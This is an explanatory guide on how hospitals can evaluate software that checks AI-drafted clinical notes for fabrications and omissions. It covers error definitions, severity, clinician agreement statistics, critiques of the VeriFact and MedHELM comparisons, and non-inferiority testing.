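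In the ramipril consultation, the GP only suspected that the drug was causing the cough. A judge told to accept reasonable inferences might also pass "Cough caused by ramipril", because ramipril is well known for causing a dry cough. A rule that allows inference therefore needs a separate rule about certainty.

The inference rule explains only part of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1%, because the second judge could also look up medical terms and drug names, and could find support for a claim anywhere in the facts taken from the consultation. The judge and the human annotators may also have flagged different claims, even though their averages were similar. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and benefits from a rule that lowers the error count. They are right that the literal rule is unusable, but that doesn't justify accepting every inference a clinician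 might have made.

A middle course is to accept any rewording that keeps the meaning, but require that the clinician stated each diagnosis, examination finding and plan. A clinician who agrees with an unstated diagnosis can add it at sign-off.

### What to check the draft against

The right source depends on what the scribe had access to and which details the clinic needs to be accurate. The products that Fox and colleagues audited had no patient record, so they could not reliably fill in a missing name. A scribe connected to the record system would have the visit date and often the patient's name and sex. When the team excluded invented identities and dates, the share of affected notes fell from 31.3% to 24.8%.

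Checking against the full record can also expose errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI-written summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. A clinician who read the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. A checker that only confirmed the new dose would have missed the incorrect explanation.

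Hospitals also need a rule for information the source doesn't provide. If a patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, the draft should mark the allergy status as unknown, and a checker should flag any draft that states a definite one.

For omissions, the hospital has to decide where in the draft a fact must appear. The panel in the audit treated a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. Another model pass examined 40 omission candidates that the panel had rejected and attributed 10 of the rejections to this rule. The rule is reasonable for a short note that everyone reads in full, but it is riskier for allergies because a prescriber may look only at the allergy section.

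### Which errors count, and how serious they must be

Audits disagree widely about what share of errors are omissions. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro) tested two commercial scribes on scripted consultations and found that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, they made up 23.1%. Much of that gap could come from the strict panel, which upheld fabrications four times as often as omissions.

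The results are closer when the unit is the same, in this case the share of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed drafts from their own clinics and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. The comparable figure in the three-product audit was 15.4%. The two methods differ so much that this agreement could be due to chance.

Unlike Fox and colleagues, the physicians in that pilot also looked for biased language. When a report gives no figure for a type of error, the reader should assume nobody looked for it, not that the rate was zero.

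Combined quality scores can hide the errors that matter most. In the Australian trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI-generated notes scored 37.06 out of 40 overall and clinicians' notes 34.6, largely because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. But the AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. Both differences are uncertain because the trial compared only 18 pairs of notes. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends reporting correctness, completeness and safety separately.

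The severity threshold can change an error rate as much as the choice of error types. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study of a scribe in an orthopaedic office, physicians gave 6 of 68 notes (8.8%) a score of 3 or less out of 5 because of critical inaccuracies. Another 34 notes scored 4. Counting every note that scored below 5 would raise the rate to 59%, although some of those notes may have lost a point for style.

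A useful definition of a serious error is based on its consequences. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. By that definition, 44% of fabrications and 16.7% of omissions were major. Fox and colleagues used a similar definition and graded 77% of their findings critical, mainly because they had already filtered out less important candidates. Other schemes have more levels, such as Aali and colleagues' four risk grades, but a hospital still has to decide which levels should trigger a flag.

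People grade findings differently even with a written definition. In the three-product audit, the physician co-author's only changes to the original severity grades were to raise 4 of 20, while the independent clinician's were to lower 3 of 12. The definition should therefore come with worked examples from the hospital's own notes.

### From error-filled sentences to affected notes

Asgari and colleagues ran one of the largest human evaluations of AI-generated notes. Each of their 18 experiments used 25 mock primary care consultations, and most tested different prompts and workflows for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two doctors reviewed each note and its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found fabrications in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

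The 450 notes averaged 0.4 fabricated sentences and 3.8 omitted sentences each, a ratio of about nine omissions to one fabrication. The percentages differ by only a little over a factor of two because fabrications are counted as a share of note sentences and omissions as a share of transcript sentences, and transcripts are much longer than notes. A fabrication was more likely to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major fabrications by 286 to 84.

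A rate of 1.47% per sentence also sounds much safer than one note in three. Suppose a note has 30 sentences, close to the average in this study, and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication. The chance that the note contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

So about 36% of notes would contain a fabrication. This is close to the 31.3% in the three-product audit only by coincidence, because that audit counted several types of error, left out those that seemed unimportant, and tested different products.

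The assumption that errors are independent is also wrong. Errors tend to cluster, because a noisy recording or a poor prompt affects many sentences at once, and a mistaken diagnosis in one sentence can lead to a mistaken plan in another. In one of the 18 experiments, the model extracted a list of facts before writing each note, and the 25 notes contained 54 fabrications, more than a quarter of the study's total. Another prompt produced 9 fabrications in 25 notes.

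When fabricated sentences cluster in the same notes, a smaller share of notes is affected. At a fabrication rate of 1.47% per sentence, 100 notes of 30 sentences each contain about 44 fabricated sentences. These would affect 44 notes if each fell in a different note, but only about 15 if they came in groups of three. The per-sentence rate is the same in both cases, so a hospital that wants to know how many notes need correction has to count the affected notes directly.

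All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product drafts clinical notes. They reported that their best configurations made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note. In their discussion, however, they compared those totals with only the major errors in the AI-generated notes. One of the two best configurations produced 10 major and 74 minor omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note. That is still below 4, but by a much smaller margin, and the human figure came from different reviewers using different rules.

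### Why physician-written notes need the same test

Without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a high error rate reflects a bad AI scribe or a harsh standard. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. An AI scribe from the company Suki wrote one note for each visit, and a physician who had not been there wrote another from the same recording. Two clinicians then reviewed both notes without knowing who or what wrote them.

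The reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes (p = 0.01). The physicians' rate provides a baseline for interpreting the AI rate, because the same reviewers answered the same question about both sets of notes. The AI rate was still 11 percentage points higher.

The 20% may mean that physicians added unsupported statements, or that reviewers treated ordinary inferences as hallucinations. Reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content, so the results can't separate these explanations or distinguish a trivial invention from a dangerous one.

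The human baseline was limited because only one physician wrote the notes in each specialty. All the paper's authors had commercial ties to Suki. Their hallucination result was unfavourable to the company's product, which makes it easier to believe. The notes date from October 2024, so they may not represent current scribes.

Other comparisons give different answers:

- Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from transcripts, and found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than in the AI-generated ones.
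- In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.
- A study led by the US Veterans Health Administration strongly favoured people. According to NEJM Clinician, 11 scribes and three clinicians wrote notes for each of five simulated visits, some with accented speech, background noise or masks. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* reports that human notes scored higher in all five cases, with the widest gap at 43.8 to 20.3 out of 50.

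The Veterans study and the Suki study used versions of the same quality questionnaire, yet in the Suki study physicians and the scribe scored almost the same, averaging 4.25 and 4.20 out of 5. One likely reason is that the Suki study tested a single product and excluded recordings too poor to transcribe. A hospital should choose comparison notes from its own clinics, including the noisy ones.

A note written by the clinician who saw the patient may include details that nobody said aloud, such as a limp the clinician noticed or an earlier test result they read. A reviewer who has only the transcript would count these as fabrications, so the evaluator should check the record and ask the clinician before counting them as errors.

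### A specification for one task

A hospital that wants a checker for AI-scribe notes in its outpatient clinics could start with something like this:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag serious errors in a draft visit note before sign-off. |
| Source | Use the transcript, together with the patient's details, allergies and medication list from the record. Auditors also listen to the audio for a sample of visits. |
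| Unit | Flag individual statements and missing facts. Report the share of notes with at least one serious error, and merge duplicates. |
| Error types | Report fabrications, omissions, misstated certainty, and wrong values or people separately. |
| Severity | An error is serious if it could change diagnosis, treatment or follow-up when left uncorrected. |
| Inference | Accept synonyms and equivalent drug names. Do not accept a diagnosis, examination finding, dose or plan that neither the clinician nor the record supplied. |
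| Location | Allergies, medicines, diagnosis and follow-up must appear in their own sections. Other facts may appear anywhere in the note. |
| Unclear source | Flag any definite statement about something inaudible or never discussed. |
| Doubtful cases | Show them to the clinician before sign-off, and count them separately in audits. |
| Comparison | Apply the same rules to clinician-written notes from the same clinics, and hide who wrote each note. |

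Other tasks need different rules. A reply to a patient may have to include advice that isn't in the patient's message, so the inference rule above would reject good replies. If the hospital later changes a rule, it should recount the errors in an old batch of notes under the new version. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of a looser rule for an improvement in the scribe.

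## Measure how far clinicians agree with one another

Two clinicians who apply the same written rules to the same draft will sometimes give different verdicts, so a checker's score should be compared with how often clinicians agree with one another. A checker that agrees with a clinician on 85% of drafts is doing well if clinicians agree with one another on 84%, but poorly if they agree on 98%. Low agreement between clinicians can also mean that the rules are vague, and the hospital should then rewrite them before it tests any software.

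### Building the reference standard

Researchers usually build a reference standard in three steps:

1. **Independent labels.** Two or more clinicians, preferably three, judge each item without seeing one another's answers or the checker's.
2. **Majority vote.** The label that most of them chose becomes the correct answer.
3. **Adjudication.** Where the vote has no winner, further clinicians judge the item or the group discusses it until they agree.

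Voting removes many careless mistakes. If three clinicians each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. The gain shrinks when they make the same mistakes. If all three miss something because they skipped the same long nursing note, their mistake is recorded as the correct answer.

A majority vote also discards information. Suppose two clinicians accept "Cough caused by ramipril" and a third objects that the GP only suspected the drug. The reference standard records the sentence as acceptable, so a checker that flags it is marked wrong, even though one of the three clinicians objected too. A hospital should therefore keep every clinician's original labels, which it also needs for measuring agreement.

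### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-clinician agreement is the percentage of items on which two clinicians give the same verdict. It can look high when errors are rare. In this invented example, two clinicians each judge 100 drafts:

| | Clinician B: unsafe | Clinician B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: unsafe | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Clinician A: safe | 5 | 89 | 94 |
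| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two clinicians agreed on 90 of the 100 drafts, but they both called 89 of those safe. Of the 11 drafts that at least one clinician called unsafe, both called only one unsafe.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each clinician here calls 94% of drafts safe and 6% unsafe. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872 of the drafts. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or 0.11.

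*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate becomes small when one label dominates. With two labels, the estimate is twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, which gives an AC1 of 0.89.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even when some labels are missing. It can also count a disagreement between neighbouring risk grades as smaller than one between the lowest and highest grades. With two raters and two possible labels, its value is close to that of kappa.

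*Randolph's kappa* assumes that someone guessing would choose every label equally often, so chance agreement is always 50% with two labels and 33% with three.

| Measure | Both clinicians call 6% unsafe | Both clinicians call 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

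When errors are rare, the same labels can give a kappa of 0.11 and an AC1 of 0.89. Statisticians have long complained that kappa is unfairly low in such cases, and AC1 avoids this problem. But these clinicians plainly don't agree on which drafts are unsafe, and an AC1 of 0.89 could lead a reader to think they do.

Kappa can also be undefined. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators put all 120 AI answers in the same category for recognising the diagnosis. Kappa could not be calculated because chance agreement was also 100%, which makes the formula divide by zero. For harmful recommendations, kappa was a perfect 1.0, but this depended on one harmful answer that both evaluators had noticed.

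The safest practice is to publish the table of counts along with any coefficient. Readers can then work out how often a second clinician agreed when the first called a draft unsafe, which in the example is one time in six.

### How VeriFact checks a hospital summary

VeriFact, the Stanford checker with the reported 93.2% agreement, has one of the largest sets of clinician labels behind it. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe how it works in four steps:

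1. **Split the summary.** VeriFact divides the text either into sentences or into *atomic claims*, short statements that each make one assertion. A language model writes the claims. The typical AI-written summary contained 8 sentences or 28 claims.
2. **Split the record.** It breaks the patient's other notes into facts in the same way and stores them in a searchable database.
3. **Retrieve evidence.** For each statement it finds up to 50 facts from the record that resemble the statement in meaning or wording. A second model then ranks them by relevance.
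4. **Judge.** An LLM judge reads the statement and the retrieved facts, chooses one of three labels and gives a reason.

The label is *supported* if the record fully backs the statement. *Not supported* covers contradictions and statements that are only partly right. *Not addressed* means the record does not mention the matter, so the statement could be a fabrication or new information.

VeriFact split an AI-written summary about a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection into 30 claims and marked 27 as supported. It rejected the claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. This catch is useful because the intubation and the septic shock were both real, and only the link between them was wrong. VeriFact marked the claim that he had been vomiting when he arrived as not addressed.

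Each step can fail. When splitting a list of tests and findings, one model produced the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which such a scan cannot show. In *FactEHR*, which covers 2,168 clinical notes, Gemini models extracted relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 extracted fewer facts and was inconsistent. In the VeriFact preprint, a later Llama model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries and also did the splitting and judging.

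The number of retrieved facts matters even more. With the best settings for atomic claims, cutting it from 50 to 5 reduced agreement with the clinicians' consensus from 88.8% to 70.9%.

The judge can also be inconsistent. Chung and colleagues give the example of a claim that taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone had altered a patient's mental state. The judge answered "not supported" when given seven facts in order of relevance, because doctors had blamed an infection, but "supported" when given the same facts in date order. A nurse had recorded that the patient took the pill, but nobody had recorded that it caused the confusion.

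### 13,290 statements and 1,618 hours

To test VeriFact, the Stanford team used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had a human-written summary and a new AI-written one. The team split both summaries into sentences and, separately, into claims, which gave 13,290 statements.

Three clinicians from a group of 25, all of whom co-authored the study, labelled each statement. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the text, and they could search a PDF of the patient's notes. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. A typical record had 25 notes averaging 375 words, so ruling out any mention of something meant searching more than 9,000 words.

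A majority vote settled the label for most statements. For 478 statements, the three clinicians chose three different labels, so two more physicians judged those independently. If these two disagreed, a third physician joined them to discuss the statement and break the tie.

Clinicians agreed with one another much more often about AI-written text:

| Text | Agreement between clinicians | Gwet's AC1 |
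|---|---|---|
| AI-written, claims | 88.5% | 0.88 |
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 0.83 |
| Human-written, claims | 73.3% | 0.64 |
| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 0.52 |

The gap is weak evidence of which text was more accurate. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had seen notes and taken part in conversations that MIMIC-III lacks, so their true statements often had no support in the available record. They also wrote in fragments, questions and instructions. About a fifth of the human-written sentences contained no complete assertion that anyone could label, compared with 0.4% of the claims that a model extracted from the same text.

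This limits where VeriFact's best results apply. Even after the team merged the two negative labels, which made the task easier, VeriFact matched the consensus on only 79.2% of human-written claims. Chung and colleagues warn that its performance could fall towards that level when a clinician edits an AI draft and adds information from outside the record. A hospital that runs the checker after editing should therefore test it on edited drafts.

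### Does VeriFact exceed the average clinician?

The preprint's abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5% and suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking facts. However, the 92.7% is VeriFact's agreement with the consensus when checking sentences, while the 88.5% is agreement between individual clinicians when checking claims.

Comparing a checker with a consensus gives it an advantage. Suppose that three clinicians and a checker each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. All four are equally good, but their agreement figures are not:

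| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One clinician with another | 82% |
| The checker with the majority of three clinicians | 88% |
| One clinician with a majority that includes their own vote | 91% |

The checker appears to beat the clinicians by six points because it is compared with the majority of clinicians, who make fewer mistakes together than the single colleague each clinician is compared with.

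The VeriFact figures allow a rough correction. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, but one of the three clinicians departs from the majority. Apart from the rare three-way splits, clinicians therefore disagree with the consensus about half as often as they disagree with each other.

| AI-written text | Sentences | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with clinician | 84.7% | 88.5% |
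| VeriFact with the consensus | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| One clinician with the consensus (estimate) | about 92% | about 94% |

By this estimate, VeriFact performs about as well as a clinician on sentences and about five points worse on claims. The estimate favours the clinicians because each of them helped decide the consensus.

We can also estimate how often VeriFact agrees with individual clinicians. A checker that always gave the consensus label would match a given clinician on about 92% of sentences. VeriFact differs from the consensus on 7.3% of sentences, so it would agree with an individual clinician on roughly 85% to 90%, depending on whether the clinicians also disagreed on those sentences. That is at least as high as the 84.7% agreement between clinicians. For claims, the range is 83% to 91%, which could be higher or lower than the 88.5% agreement between clinicians.

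The results therefore support the abstract's claim less well than the more modest one in the body of the preprint, that VeriFact performs as well as individual clinicians. The clinicians also averaged only five years of practice, though this varied widely, so many were probably early in their careers.

The 92.7% figure is the best result from 72 combinations of settings, all tested on the same patients. Picking the best result probably inflated the figure only slightly, because many of the combinations that retrieved 50 facts scored above 90%.

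#### A checker that approves everything

A bigger problem is that high agreement was easy to reach. On AI-written claims, raw agreement was 88.5%, and AC1, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88. For the correction to be that small, at least about nine in ten of the clinicians' labels must have been "supported". A program that marked every claim as supported would agree with individual clinicians about 90% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another. It would probably match the consensus at least as often as VeriFact did.

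VeriFact may still be far more useful than such a program because it flags errors and explains why, but neither 88.8% nor 92.7% shows this. The sensitivity and specificity that the preprint reports for each label are better evidence. In one of its best configurations, VeriFact never labeled an AI-written sentence "not addressed". It tended to choose "not supported" instead, which matters less if a clinician will check sentences with either label.

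#### The published version

VeriFact's peer-reviewed paper appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. HLTH reported its result as 93.2% against 88.5%, and Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives the same figures. The 93.2% is higher than the percentage reported earlier, but the comparison is no fairer because it is still between agreement with a consensus and agreement between individuals.

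Researchers can now compare VeriFact with clinicians more fairly. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) contains the labels behind the published paper, now covering 13,070 statements, and verdicts from judges built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models. It includes each clinician's individual labels, so a researcher could leave out one clinician at a time, then score that clinician and VeriFact against the remaining two on the same statements. To claim that VeriFact is no worse than a clinician, the researcher would also need a non-inferiority test, with the acceptable margin fixed in advance.

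### Why agreement fell to 34%

Chung and colleagues also looked separately at claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". On AI-written claims of this kind, agreement between clinicians fell from 88.5% to 34.0%, and AC1 fell to 0.09. Much of the drop comes from how the researchers selected the claims, so the 34.0% figure does not mean that clinicians agree about errors only a third of the time.

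The selection removes every claim that all three clinicians marked as supported, and those claims supplied most of the agreement. Only these patterns remain:

| The three labels | Pairs of clinicians who agree |
|---|---|
| All "not supported" | 3 of 3 |
| Two the same, one different | 1 of 3 |
| One of each label | 0 of 3 |

When one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, agreement on that claim is always one-third. If one clinician marks a claim "not supported" by mistake and the other two correctly mark it "supported", the claim enters the selected group and scores 33%. Selecting claims that at least one clinician marked "supported" has almost no effect, because nearly all the AI-written claims qualify, and agreement in that group was 88.7%.

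The result is still informative despite the selection. If clinicians had usually recognised the same unsupported claims, many selected claims would have had three matching labels, and agreement would have been well above one-third.

In the published counts, 3,402 statements across all the text had at least one "not supported" label, and 478 of them (14%) were three-way splits. Those splits lower average agreement below one-third, while unanimous statements raise it. Since the average was near one-third for every type of text, only about 7% of the 3,402 statements can have been unanimous.

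The three clinicians rarely all agreed that a statement was unsupported. Some disagreements were mild, such as when one clinician chose "not supported" and another chose "not addressed" for a statement that both considered faulty. Even so, a checker's measured sensitivity to unsupported statements depends mostly on labels that at least one clinician disputed.

### MedHELM's jury and 20 clinicians

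A well-known result about juries of language models has the same mismatch between a consensus and individuals. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) built MedHELM, a set of 35 tests of language models on medical tasks. The work was later published in *Nature Medicine* as *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026). For tasks with free-text answers, a jury of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The final score was the average of these nine ratings.

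To check the jury, 20 clinicians scored a sample of 56 outputs (31 visit notes and 25 answers to patients' questions) on the same scales. At least two clinicians scored each output. The team measured agreement with an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is higher when raters give high and low scores to the same items.

| Agreement measured by ICC | All 56 | Visit notes | Patients' questions |
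|---|---|---|---|
| Jury with the clinicians' average | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Clinician with clinician | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-L with the clinicians' average | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore with the clinicians' average | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

ROUGE-L is a version of the word-overlap score, and BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling. The preprint concludes that the jury mirrors clinicians' judgment better than these older measures and can stand in for clinician raters. The combined figures give some support to this conclusion, but the jury agreed with clinicians less than ROUGE-L did on visit notes, and slightly less than BERTScore did on patients' questions.

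None of these differences is reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and on visit notes it runs from 0 to 0.67.

The comparison also favours the jury, because the team compared the jury with the clinicians' average score but compared clinicians with one another in pairs. The type of ICC they used estimates the reliability of the average of two ratings. Converted into ordinary correlations, the jury's 0.47 becomes about 0.31 and the clinicians' 0.43 becomes about 0.27. If clinicians correlate with one another at 0.27, a single clinician should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of two colleagues. That is slightly higher than the jury's 0.31, so the jury's lead may come entirely from how the team made the comparison.

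By either calculation, the clinicians agreed only weakly, so matching them is an easy standard to meet. The ICC also doesn't measure whether the jury scores too generously, because the team rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in strictness before comparing them. Adding one point to every score the jury gave would not have changed the ICC.

A better scoring guide may improve agreement. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which Croxford and colleagues assessed summaries of patients' records using a tested questionnaire with nine defined qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini reached an ICC of 0.82 with clinicians. It took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about 10 minutes. The documents differed from MedHELM's, so the questionnaire may explain only part of the gap.

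### Does more detailed rating raise agreement?

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that splitting text into smaller pieces can make experts agree more, depending on the question they were asked. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked through a health app, each with one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, with three physicians rating each one. Sometimes they judged the whole answer, and sometimes they judged up to six of its sentences one at a time.

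The values below are Randolph's kappa:

| Question | Whole answer | Each sentence | Sentence ratings combined into a verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Does it explain the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

A physician can usually judge whether a sentence is correct without reading the rest of the answer. Relevance depends on the whole answer, so agreement about relevance fell sharply when physicians had to judge each sentence separately. Agreement about risks was low whether physicians judged single sentences or whole answers. To notice a missing warning, a physician has to decide what the answer should have contained, and physicians disagree about that. Omissions in clinical notes are difficult to judge for the same reason.

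Part of the gain on correctness may come from the choice of coefficient. With two labels, a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 means raw agreement of 94%. In the sentence-by-sentence ratings, the three sources had average correctness scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, so the physicians found very little wrong. Two people who each approved 97% of answers at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

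The level of detail also changed whether the physicians' or the models' answers scored higher. When the physicians judged whole answers, they gave their colleagues' answers 0.78 for correctness and the models' answers 0.92 and 0.93. When they judged sentences, the human answers scored 0.99, higher than either model's. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked the human answers down for being shorter. A claim that a model writes more accurately than doctors could therefore depend on whether the raters judged whole answers or single sentences.

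Rating up to six sentences took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. Rating only three sentences would take about as long as a whole-answer rating, and the results still correlated at above 0.8 with those from six. Rating three is sensible for estimating average quality, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular answer is safe, because a dangerous sentence may be among those nobody rated.

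The team also tested GPT-4o as a judge. On correctness and relevance, its agreement with the experts was similar to the experts' agreement with one another, and sometimes higher. As in the VeriFact and MedHELM studies, the team compared the judge with the experts' average.

These results suggest that clinicians checking a hospital's visit notes can label fabrications and wrong doses statement by statement, but should read the whole note when they look for omissions. A list of facts that every note must include, such as allergies and follow-up, would give them less to disagree about.

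### Noise and legitimate difference

According to Chung and colleagues, clinicians may label the same statement differently because they search the record in different ways, interpret what they find differently, and set different thresholds for calling a statement supported. These causes of disagreement need different remedies.

Disagreement that comes from differences in searching is mostly noise. If one clinician finds the note that contradicts a claim and two miss it, the evidence can settle the matter, but a majority vote gives the wrong answer. In the VeriFact study, only three-way splits went to further physicians. By the estimate above, about one in six AI-written claims had a two-to-one split, which was decided by majority without discussion. Some of VeriFact's apparent false alarms could therefore be real errors that most of the clinicians overlooked.

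The remedy is to show each clinician the passages the others relied on and ask for a second verdict. This takes much less time than a new search and also works for passages the checker found. The clinicians should not know which passages came from the checker, or they may defer to it.

Clinicians can read the same passage and still interpret it differently. In one example from VeriFact's instructions to its judge, a patient's record lists allergies to latex and to cefazolin, an antibiotic related to penicillin, and the draft claims an allergy to penicillin. The instructions give "not addressed" as the right answer because the record doesn't mention penicillin. A clinician could reasonably answer "not supported", since penicillin isn't on the record's list of allergies. A clearer definition would resolve this disagreement.

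Clinicians can have legitimate reasons for using different thresholds, and a shared definition would only hide those differences. A GP and a kidney specialist may disagree about whether a summary can leave out a slightly raised potassium result, because they would do different things with the information. Forcing them to choose one label makes the reference standard wrong for one of their clinics. The hospital could set separate rules for each specialty, or let the person who will use the document decide.

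Asking clinicians to label some items again a few weeks later helps separate these causes. A clinician who often contradicts their own earlier labels is inconsistent, whereas one who repeats the same minority answer probably holds a different view. Bologna and colleagues tried this with six answers per physician, which was too few to show anything.

Once the noise is gone, the hospital can score a checker separately on items where the clinicians agreed and items where they still differ. Missing an error that all three clinicians recognised is a clear failure, but flagging a sentence that one of them would also have flagged may not be a mistake. Counting such flags as false alarms would push the developer towards a checker that flags nothing when clinicians disagree. The hospital should not require a majority to confirm a serious error. If one clinician can point to a line in the record that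 gives a different dose from the draft, the draft is wrong, however many colleagues approved it.

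## Test whether a checker matches a single clinician

VeriFact and MedHELM compared software with a consensus of clinicians but compared individual clinicians with one another, which made the software look better. A fair test scores the checker and individual clinicians against the same reference. It also needs a limit on how much worse than a clinician the checker may be, because chance will put one slightly ahead in any sample.

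### A like-for-like comparison

Suppose seven clinicians have each labelled the same 200 drafts as safe or unsafe, and a hospital wants to know whether a checker could do the work of one of them. It can find out in five steps:

1. **Fix a margin.** Before anyone sees the results, the hospital decides on the largest shortfall it would accept, such as 10 percentage points. This is the *non-inferiority margin*.
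2. **Leave one clinician out.** The majority label of the other six becomes the reference.
3. **Score both against it.** The hospital measures how well the seventh clinician and the checker each match those six colleagues, and takes the difference.
4. **Repeat for every clinician.** The result is the average of the seven differences.
5. **Calculate an interval.** If the whole 95% confidence interval for the average lies above −10 points, the checker is *non-inferior* to a single clinician.

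Leaving out a clinician's own label stops clinicians from getting credit for agreeing with themselves. Drafts about the same patient have to be grouped when calculating the interval, because a checker that misreads one will probably misread the others.

Whether a model appears to outperform a physician can depend on what the physician is compared with. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models judged AI-written answers to 200 exam-style questions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus. That is higher than the average of 0.612 between pairs of physicians, but slightly lower than the 0.709 physicians averaged when each was scored against the consensus of the other nine.

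Even this comparison was slightly unequal. The model's reference came from ten physicians and each physician's from nine, which slightly favours the model. Physicians could also decline to judge an answer, which they did more often on hard questions, and the analysis excluded those cases. Gemini 3 Flash never declined, so its score includes answers that a physician might have skipped. The confidence intervals for the model and the physicians overlap, but as Philipp and colleagues point out, overlap does not show that they are equivalent.

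The choice of reference can change how well a judge appears to perform. Li and colleagues cite a study in which a judge's agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. Adding experts makes the first standard easier to meet, because the judge has to match only one of them.

### Why finding no difference proves little

In a hypothetical trial, a clinician and a checker review the same 20 unsafe drafts. The clinician catches 16 and the checker catches 13. Both catch 11, the clinician alone catches 5, the checker alone catches 2, and both miss 2. A standard significance test gives P = 0.45, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference". But the 95% confidence interval for the checker's catch rate minus the clinician's runs from −40 to 10 percentage points, so the checker might be far worse than the clinician.

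The table compares this trial with two larger ones, using a margin of 10 points:

| Unsafe drafts | Checker minus clinician | 95% interval | Significance test | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −15 points | −40 to 10 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 400 | −15 points | −21 to −9 | Checker worse | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −3 points | −5 to −1 | Checker worse | Yes |

The 400-draft trial has the same catch rates as the 20-draft trial, but it has enough drafts to show that the checker is worse than the clinician. In the largest trial the checker is also worse, but by an amount the hospital had decided it could accept.

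A developer who relies on a significance test benefits from running a small trial, because a small trial rarely detects a difference. With a non-inferiority test, a small trial is a disadvantage, because it gives a wide confidence interval that will probably cross the margin.

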